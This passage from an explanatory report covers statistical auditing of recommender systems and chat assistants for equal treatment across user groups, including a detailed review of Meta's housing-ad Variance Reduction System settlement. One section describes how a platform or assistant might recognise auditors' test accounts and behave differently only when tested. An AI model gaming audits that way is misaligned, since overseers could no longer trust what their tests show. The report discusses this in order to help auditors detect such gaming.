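| Left-leaning | −6.1% (n.s.) | −1.4% (n.s.) | −17.0% |

These percentages are changes relative to small shares. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the Following feed, so a 39% increase brings them to about 5.4%. The table doesn't show that X breaks an invariance rule on politics, because the left-leaning and right-leaning accounts liked and followed different things.

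Comparing accounts with the same persona tests for invariance, and the results were mostly null. Across six kinds of post and three signals, only two of the 18 average effects had p-values below 0.05. Showing an older age added 0.8 percentage points to the extra toxic content in the For You feed, and showing a more urban location removed 1.6 points of the extra polarising content. With 18 independent comparisons, there is a 60% chance of at least one such result even if the signals have no effect. Morosini and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which sets stricter limits when there are many tests. Under it, the smallest of 18 p-values has to be below about 0.003 to be significant on its own. Theirs was 0.024, and neither effect remained significant.

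These null results are fairly informative because every 95% confidence interval lay within four points of zero. For these signals and kinds of post, X would have met a rule that allowed average gaps of up to five points.

The averages may still hide differences between personas. When the researchers estimated each persona's response separately, 26 of 252 effects had p-values below 0.05, about twice as many as chance would produce. For every kind of post, joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that all the effects were zero. The same change seems to have increased the amount of a type of content for some personas and reduced it for others. Because each group had only 20 accounts, Morosini and colleagues call this part exploratory and don't rely on any single persona's result.

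The accounts were also brand new, and X may rely more on profile details when an account has little history. Each group followed the same instructions whatever its stated age, so the experiment couldn't detect unequal treatment that results from real differences in how older people behave.

Multiple comparisons are a problem for Cen and Shah's audit too. In the basic version, a platform fails the audit if it fails on any pair. With 100 independent pairs and a 5% false-alarm rate on each, a compliant platform would fail more than 99% of the time. Cen and Shah also describe a version that allows a platform to fail on a set share of pairs. If the limit is 10 out of 100, the compliant platform fails about 1% of the time. But a platform could then mistreat a few pairs in every audit without exceeding the limit, so an auditor should use fresh data to retest the pairs that failed.

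### Comparing replies in free text

Testers have to label text before they can count what it contains. Morosini and colleagues used a language model to classify posts as political or polarising and checked its labels against 200 posts they had labelled by hand. A chat assistant's replies are harder to label, because each can contain several arguments and their order matters.

An auditor can fix a list of arguments before she collects any replies. A person or a model then records which arguments each reply contains and which comes first, without seeing the customer's message, since a labeller who knows that the customer was frantic may read alarm into the answer. The auditor can then compare shares between the groups as usual. If 10% of the labels are wrong in each group, a gap of five points will look like four, and she will need about 2,400 replies per group instead of 1,530 to detect it.

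An easier method is to have a program score how similar the texts are. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) uses such a score to compare ChatGPT's replies when its custom instructions or memory indicate different political orientations. But two replies to the same user also differ, so a low score between groups doesn't by itself show that the user's politics made a difference. The auditor has to check whether replies differ more between groups than within them. One way is to shuffle the group labels a thousand times and see how often the shuffled groups differ at least as much as the real ones. Even a clear difference doesn't show whether the arguments changed or only the greeting, so someone has to read the replies. The paper also includes a qualitative analysis.

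OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) is an early large example of testing a chatbot with matched users. The researchers gave the chatbot the same prompts with different stored names, collected several replies each time, and compared them for quality, harmful stereotypes and more general biases.

Changing a name is easy and leaves the request the same, but it tests the effect of very little of what an assistant knows about a person. The study acknowledges that the method misses differences in what groups write about and how they write. It would therefore miss the problem for the insurer's anxious customers, which is entirely about writing style. Names also vary in how strongly they signal gender, race, religion and age.

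Later work suggests that an auditor can get opposite results depending on how she signals the user's trait. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compares names, explicit statements and chat histories as cues. On one set of questions, the difference in average score between users aged 35 to 54 and users over 55 was 0.009 when the user stated their age, −0.007 when a name in the user's message suggested it, and −0.019 when the cue was a human chat history. All three differences were small but statistically significant. A company could choose the cue that makes its system look best, so a rule should specify the cues in advance and include the ones that real users give off.

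*Same Question, Different Answers* (Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an audit of arguments, because it compares which facts each reply covers. The researchers put four questions about quitting smoking to six models on behalf of 12 personas and collected 2,880 replies, an average of ten for each combination of model, question and persona. The content of the replies varied with the persona. The personas differed in life stage, expertise and smoking history all at once, so the researchers don't attribute the differences to any one trait. Some of the differences may also be appropriate, since heavy and occasional smokers need different advice.

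They also tested a prompt that narrowed the differences between personas in every model. It increased the number of facts covered in some models and decreased it in others. Where coverage fell, the narrower gap looks like levelling down, but an auditor who measured only the gap would have recorded an improvement. An audit of free text should therefore report how many relevant arguments each group got, as well as how far the groups differed.

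### When the system can recognise the auditor

A black-box test measures how a system treats the auditor's invented users, and a company may treat those users unusually well. Huleihel and Refael warn that an uncooperative platform could comply while an auditor tests it and stop afterwards. They propose monitoring for longer, which makes brief compliance harder to get away with. Longer monitoring doesn't help if the platform can recognise the auditor's accounts, because it can then treat them well for as long as they exist.

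Fake accounts are often recognisable. Morosini and colleagues had to add human-looking delays, create the accounts at different times and match each internet address to its stated location so that X wouldn't suspend the accounts. Platforms have good reasons to detect bots, but the same tools could identify an audit. A chat assistant might detect that thousands of customers are asking about extended cover in nearly the same words, so the auditor should vary the wording, spread the conversations over weeks and never announce the dates.

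The auditor can also compare her results with the company's archive of real replies. Suppose the insurer normally follows policy T but switches to policy H whenever it detects a test. The auditor's conversations, weighted to match the real customers, will lead with risk 60% of the time, while the archive will show 70%. That gap reveals the cheating even if the archive contains no customer details. An insurer that cheated more carefully would lead with risk for 70% of test customers, whatever their temperament, so that the totals would match and the groups would look equal.

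To catch that, the auditor needs real customers. In *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), volunteers paste 13 set questions into their own ChatGPT accounts, starting a new chat for each so that one question can't affect the next, and then copy back the replies. The assistant can draw on their real settings and memories, which invented users don't have. But the volunteers differ in many ways, so this method can't isolate one attribute as well as a pair of invented users can. And if everyone pastes the same 13 questions, the company can learn to recognise those too. An auditor could instead ask volunteers to donate conversations they had before they heard about the audit.

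## Meta's limits on skewed delivery of housing advertisements

In January 2023 Meta agreed with the US Justice Department on numerical limits to how much the people who see a housing advertisement may differ, by sex and estimated race, from those eligible to see it. An outside reviewer confirmed that Meta met the limits in early 2023 and again in mid-2024. Independent researchers found that Meta's system reduces these differences, but also makes advertisements reach fewer people and cost more.

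### The settlement

The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022 under the Fair Housing Act, which forbids discrimination in housing. According to its case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the department alleged in its complaint that Meta's algorithms relied partly on protected characteristics to determine who received housing advertisements. The department accused Meta both of intentionally classifying users by those characteristics and of running algorithms that affected protected groups differently.

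Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the same month. It paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the act then allowed but a trivial sum for Meta. More importantly, Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing, agreed not to offer housing advertisers targeting options that directly describe protected characteristics, and had to build what became the Variance Reduction System. The complaint listed seven characteristics, including religion and disability, but the system covers only sex and race or ethnicity.

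Restricting advertisers' targeting choices wouldn't have been enough to prevent skewed delivery. When someone opens Facebook, Meta runs an auction among the advertisements that could fill the space, and the winner depends partly on Meta's estimate of how likely that person is to click. An advertiser can target men and women equally and still reach mostly women if Meta estimates that women are more likely to click.

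### How the settlement measures skew

For each advertisement, the settlement compares two sets of shares, for which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formulas. The eligible audience $\mathcal{E}$ is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting criteria and has seen at least one advertisement on Meta in the past 30 days. A group's *eligible ratio* is its share of that audience, with each user $u$ weighted by the number $n_u$ of advertisements she saw in those 30 days. Its *delivery ratio* is its share of the impressions, meaning the times that Meta showed this particular advertisement to someone. For a group $g$,

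$$E_g = \frac{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{E} \cap g} n_u}{\sum_{u \in \mathcal{E}} n_u}, \qquad D_g = \frac{\text{impressions to } g}{\text{all impressions}}, \qquad V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|.$$

The "variance" $V$ in the settlement is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares, not variance in the usual statistical sense. If women make up 55% of the eligible audience and get 650 of an advertisement's 1,000 impressions, the variance is 10%, and moving 100 impressions from women to men would remove it.

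Published accounts disagree about which advertisements $n_u$ counts. Imana and colleagues include advertisements of every kind, while Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), the outside reviewer's first report, includes only housing advertisements. If Meta had been showing housing advertisements mostly to White users, weighting by housing advertisements alone would build that skew into the baseline.

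### Who sees an advertisement and what a user sees

An invariance rule usually starts with a user and asks what she is likely to see. The settlement starts with an advertisement and asks who saw it. Bayes' rule connects the two. If all advertisements have the same eligible audience, and the weights match how many advertisements each group sees, then for an advertisement $m$

$$\frac{P(m \mid g)}{P(m)} = \frac{D_g}{E_g}.$$

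When every advertisement has zero variance, the right-hand side is always 1, so every group sees each advertisement at the same rate. This is the equal-shares definition, and the two ways of measuring agree exactly.

If the rule allows some variance, groups can still see an advertisement at different rates, especially when one group is small. With two equally large groups, a variance of 10% means that one group sees the advertisement 1.5 times as often as the other. With the same variance, a group that makes up 10% of the eligible audience could get no impressions at all.

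This could plausibly happen with race. Guidehouse generated about 10,000 synthetic users from census surnames and ZIP codes, and Meta's method for estimating race classified about 7% of them as Black. If all the synthetic users were the eligible audience, an advertisement shown to none of those classified as Black could have a variance of about 7%. That delivery would be within the 10% limit, but a cap on ratios would forbid it.

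### The targets and the reviewer's checks

The settlement requires only a set share of advertisements to stay within the limits. This share is called coverage, and Meta had to raise it in steps during 2023. This table covers advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions. The later results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

| Limit on variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
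|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods. Slightly lower targets apply to all advertisements with at least 300 impressions, and smaller ones are exempt.

The reviewer, Guidehouse, could only partly verify these figures. It tested parts of Meta's calculation on synthetic data, then recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement. Its results matched Meta's exactly, but this check would catch only mistakes in the arithmetic, not mistakes in the totals. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse had no access to Meta's internal data and ran no test advertisements. Meta also proposed Guidehouse for the job and pays it, though the Justice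 Department had to consent.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Meta's users can state their sex in their profiles, but Meta doesn't record their race. It estimates race using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname and ZIP code to give a probability for each racial or ethnic group. If one probability exceeds 50%, Meta assigns the person to that group. Otherwise, it labels the person "unknown" and excludes them from the calculation for race. Meta also adds random noise to the group totals to protect privacy.

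The choice of a 50% threshold can affect whether a company passes. In Guidehouse's synthetic data, without the noise, 96.0% of advertisements stayed within the 10% limit when the threshold was 50%, but only 59.5% did when it was 60%. A company required to keep 81% of advertisements within the limit would therefore pass at the first threshold and fail at the second. Guidehouse found that both thresholds were in the range that balances accuracy well against the number of people classified, and it judged Meta's choice reasonable. Results for real advertisements may depend less on the threshold, since Guidehouse assigned the synthetic impressions at random.

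Noise can also greatly distort the variance measured for a single advertisement. When Meta processed the same synthetic data 30 times, the measured variance of one advertisement ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. Coverage varied much less because it pools many advertisements. On average, the noise made Meta's results look worse, reducing coverage at the 10% limit from 96.0% to 85.3%.

### How Meta adjusts the bids

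Each advertisement competes in Meta's auctions with a total value of

$$\text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score},$$

where the action rate is usually something like the chance of a click. The Variance Reduction System measures the skew while the advertisement is running and multiplies the bid by a factor that makes the advertisement more or less likely to win.

Suppose a landlord bids 10 dollars for a click on an advertisement. Meta estimates the chance of a click at 2% for a woman and 1% for a man, so, leaving quality aside, the advertisement is worth 20 cents for her and 10 cents for him. If a rival advertisement is worth 15 cents for either of them, the landlord reaches only the woman. Multiplying the bid for the man by 1.6 removes the gap by raising his value to 16 cents, so he sees the advertisement too. Multiplying the bid for the woman by 0.7 instead removes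 the gap by levelling down, because her value falls to 14 cents and neither of them sees the advertisement.

The program that chooses the adjustment never receives a person's sex or race. Imana and colleagues explain that it uses a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest noisy measurement of variance to predict whether raising or lowering the bid will reduce the skew. It therefore relies on proxies to reduce the skew, although proxies usually let a forbidden attribute back into a system.

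### An outside test with paired campaigns

The researchers tested the system by buying pairs of advertisements, a method that goes back to work by Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues in 2019. An auditor runs two advertisements with the same budget, at the same time and targeted at the same audience, so that who is online and what rivals bid affect both equally. If the advertisements still reach different audiences, the cause is probably how Meta's algorithm treats them.

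*Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) paired for-profit colleges with public ones that offered similar opportunities. Meta showed the for-profit colleges' advertisements to a higher proportion of Black users than the public colleges' advertisements, and the difference was statistically significant for two of the three pairs. The Variance Reduction System did not cover education advertisements, so it did not correct this skew.

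Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, but it does report their locations. Auditors can take names from public voter records and build an audience of Black voters from some areas and White voters from others. The location of each impression then reveals the viewer's race.

For the 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues ran two copies of each advertisement and declared only one as a housing advertisement, so that Meta's system applied only to that copy. The six advertisements were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. The researchers couldn't use real housing advertisements, because Meta requires advertisers to declare them. Each copy ran for a day on a $20 budget. The researchers tested race and sex separately and repeated each test on three audiences of North Carolina voters, making 36 pairs.

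Without the system, variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs used to test it. With the system, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex needed less reduction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

Only Meta has the data to calculate the eligible ratio, so the researchers estimated it from the average delivery of the advertisements that ran under the system, which was 42% Black and 58% White. If those advertisements reached similar mixes of people, each would be fairly close to that average whatever the true ratio was. The test is therefore good evidence that the system moves very different advertisements towards the same mix of people, but weaker evidence that the mix is the one the settlement requires. The researchers also ran the two copies on separate audiences to stop them bidding against each other, so competition from other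 advertisers may have differed.

### Fairer delivery to fewer people

With the same budgets, the system reduced the number of people each advertisement reached by 9.82% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.02%. Advertisers therefore paid for the more even audience.

Imana and colleagues looked for levelling down in the hair-product advertisement, which without the system went disproportionately to Black users and to women. In four of the six pairs, the system reduced the number of people reached in both groups being compared. In a fifth, one group lost a lot without a corresponding gain in the other. This is a small sample from one cheap advertisement, but the settlement doesn't prevent such a result. Its targets cover only the share each group gets, so an advertisement can meet them while reaching almost nobody. The researchers suggest requiring that the total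 number of impressions not fall.

The settlement covers only housing, as ProPublica reported in 2022, but Meta voluntarily promised to apply the system to employment and credit ads too. In a January 2023 announcement, quoted in TipRanks' *Meta Platforms issues update on ads fairness efforts*, Meta described the system as a way to "help advance the equitable distribution of ads" and said it planned the extension for the coming year.

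Black users received 43–44% of the hair-product advertisement's impressions when the researchers declared it as housing, 55–60% when they declared it as employment or credit, and 60–65% when they made no declaration. Variance stayed above 10% in employment and credit, the two voluntary categories. The test used one advertisement on three audiences, but it suggests that Meta held itself to a looser standard where no court was monitoring it.

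### What the terms leave out

Because the settlement's variance measure uses impressions rather than people reached, Meta could lower an advertisement's variance by showing it repeatedly to the same people. Imana and colleagues give the extreme example of an advertisement that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero, even though the advertisement reached 100 men and only one woman.

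Coverage also counts every advertisement equally, whatever its size. If 81% of advertisements must meet the limit, Meta may choose which 19% don't. Imana and colleagues estimated what share of impressions Meta could exempt this way, using data on about 33,000 political advertisements and assuming that housing follows a similar pattern of a few huge campaigns and many small ones. The largest 19% of advertisements accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. At the stricter 5% limit for race, Meta may leave out 39% of advertisements, and the largest 39% accounted for 90.3% of impressions. The terms allow Meta to exempt its biggest customers, but the researchers don't claim that it did. They recommend separate targets for large and small advertisements.

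A regulator could also weight advertisements by their impressions. With two equally large groups and a common eligible audience, the total variation distance between the mixes of advertisements the groups see is exactly twice the impression-weighted average of the variances. If every advertisement had a variance of 10%, the mixes could be 20 points apart. An unweighted count of passes doesn't limit this distance, because a few large advertisements that fail may make up most of what people see.

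### Splitting the budget instead

Imana and colleagues tried a cruder method to find out whether the loss of reach was unavoidable. They split the 20 dollars equally among separate campaigns for Black women, Black men, White women and White men. In another 36 comparisons, these campaigns nearly always reached more women, men, Black users and White users than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost per person.

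The experiment shows that the loss was partly Meta's choice. It doesn't show that fairness can be achieved without any loss, because it compares budget-splitting with Meta's system, not with ordinary delivery. Equal budgets also may not produce equal impressions, since some groups cost more to reach. Most advertisers don't know the race of the people they want to reach, so Meta would have to split the budget for them. That might create legal problems, because sorting users by race to deliver advertisements is close to what the Justice Department accused Meta of doing.

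### After June 2026

The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and the Justice Department had announced that the court would oversee it until then. It is unclear what happened later. The department's case page was last updated in January 2025 and shows neither an extension nor an early end. It lists five reviewer's reports, the latest from October 2024 with a December update, although Meta was required to submit a compliance report every four months.

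Meta's advertising rules from September 2026, as captured by ConductAtlas (2026), still mention employment, housing and financial advertisements as a group with its own rules. The Variance Reduction System used to activate when advertisers declared that an advertisement belonged to one of these categories. But the categories also restrict targeting, so their presence in the rules doesn't show that Meta still adjusts bids.

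### From housing advertisements to arguments

Someone who never sees a housing advertisement loses a chance at a home, so a difference between groups in who sees the advertisements is a plausible sign of harm. A similar difference in who sees an argument can result from good advice, because an argument may be useful to one reader and useless to another.

The insurer's policy H would exceed Meta's 10% limit even though it gives relevant advice and depends only on the age of the house. H leads with cost for 15 anxious customers and 25 calm ones, so anxious customers make up 37.5% of that argument's audience but 50% of all customers, a variance of 12.5%.

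Measuring each type of house separately solves this. Three quarters of the customers in old houses are anxious, and so are three quarters of those to whom H mentions risk first, so the variance is zero. House type, a permitted feature, then defines the eligible audience, much as an advertiser's targeting criteria do in the settlement. But a 10% limit would still be too loose for policy T, which responds to temperament. Among customers in old houses, T leads with risk for 27 of the 30 anxious customers and 5 of the 10 calm ones. The group that hears about risk first is therefore 84% anxious against an expected 75%, which is within the limit even though the two groups' chances of hearing about risk first differ by 40 points. The violation would show up only in the measurement for the cost argument, where the variance is 37.5%.

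Levelling down is also harder to see in an adviser than in advertising. When an advertisement reaches fewer people, an auditor can count the loss. The insurer's assistant always opens with some argument, so the number of openings stays the same, and the auditor has to check whether they fit the customers' houses.

Counting impressions, rather than people reached, may be right for arguments. Showing someone the same housing advertisement twice adds little more than showing it once, but hearing about burst pipes five times in one conversation is probably more frightening than hearing about them once. A rule for an assistant should limit both how many people in each group hear an argument and how often they hear it.

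The settlement measures each item separately, which is the part most worth copying. A cap on the distance between the groups allowed the upsetting story about a burst pipe because so few customers hear it. On Meta's measure, the story has a variance of 45%, far over the limit, because nearly everyone who hears it is anxious. That figure does not depend on how often the assistant tells the story.
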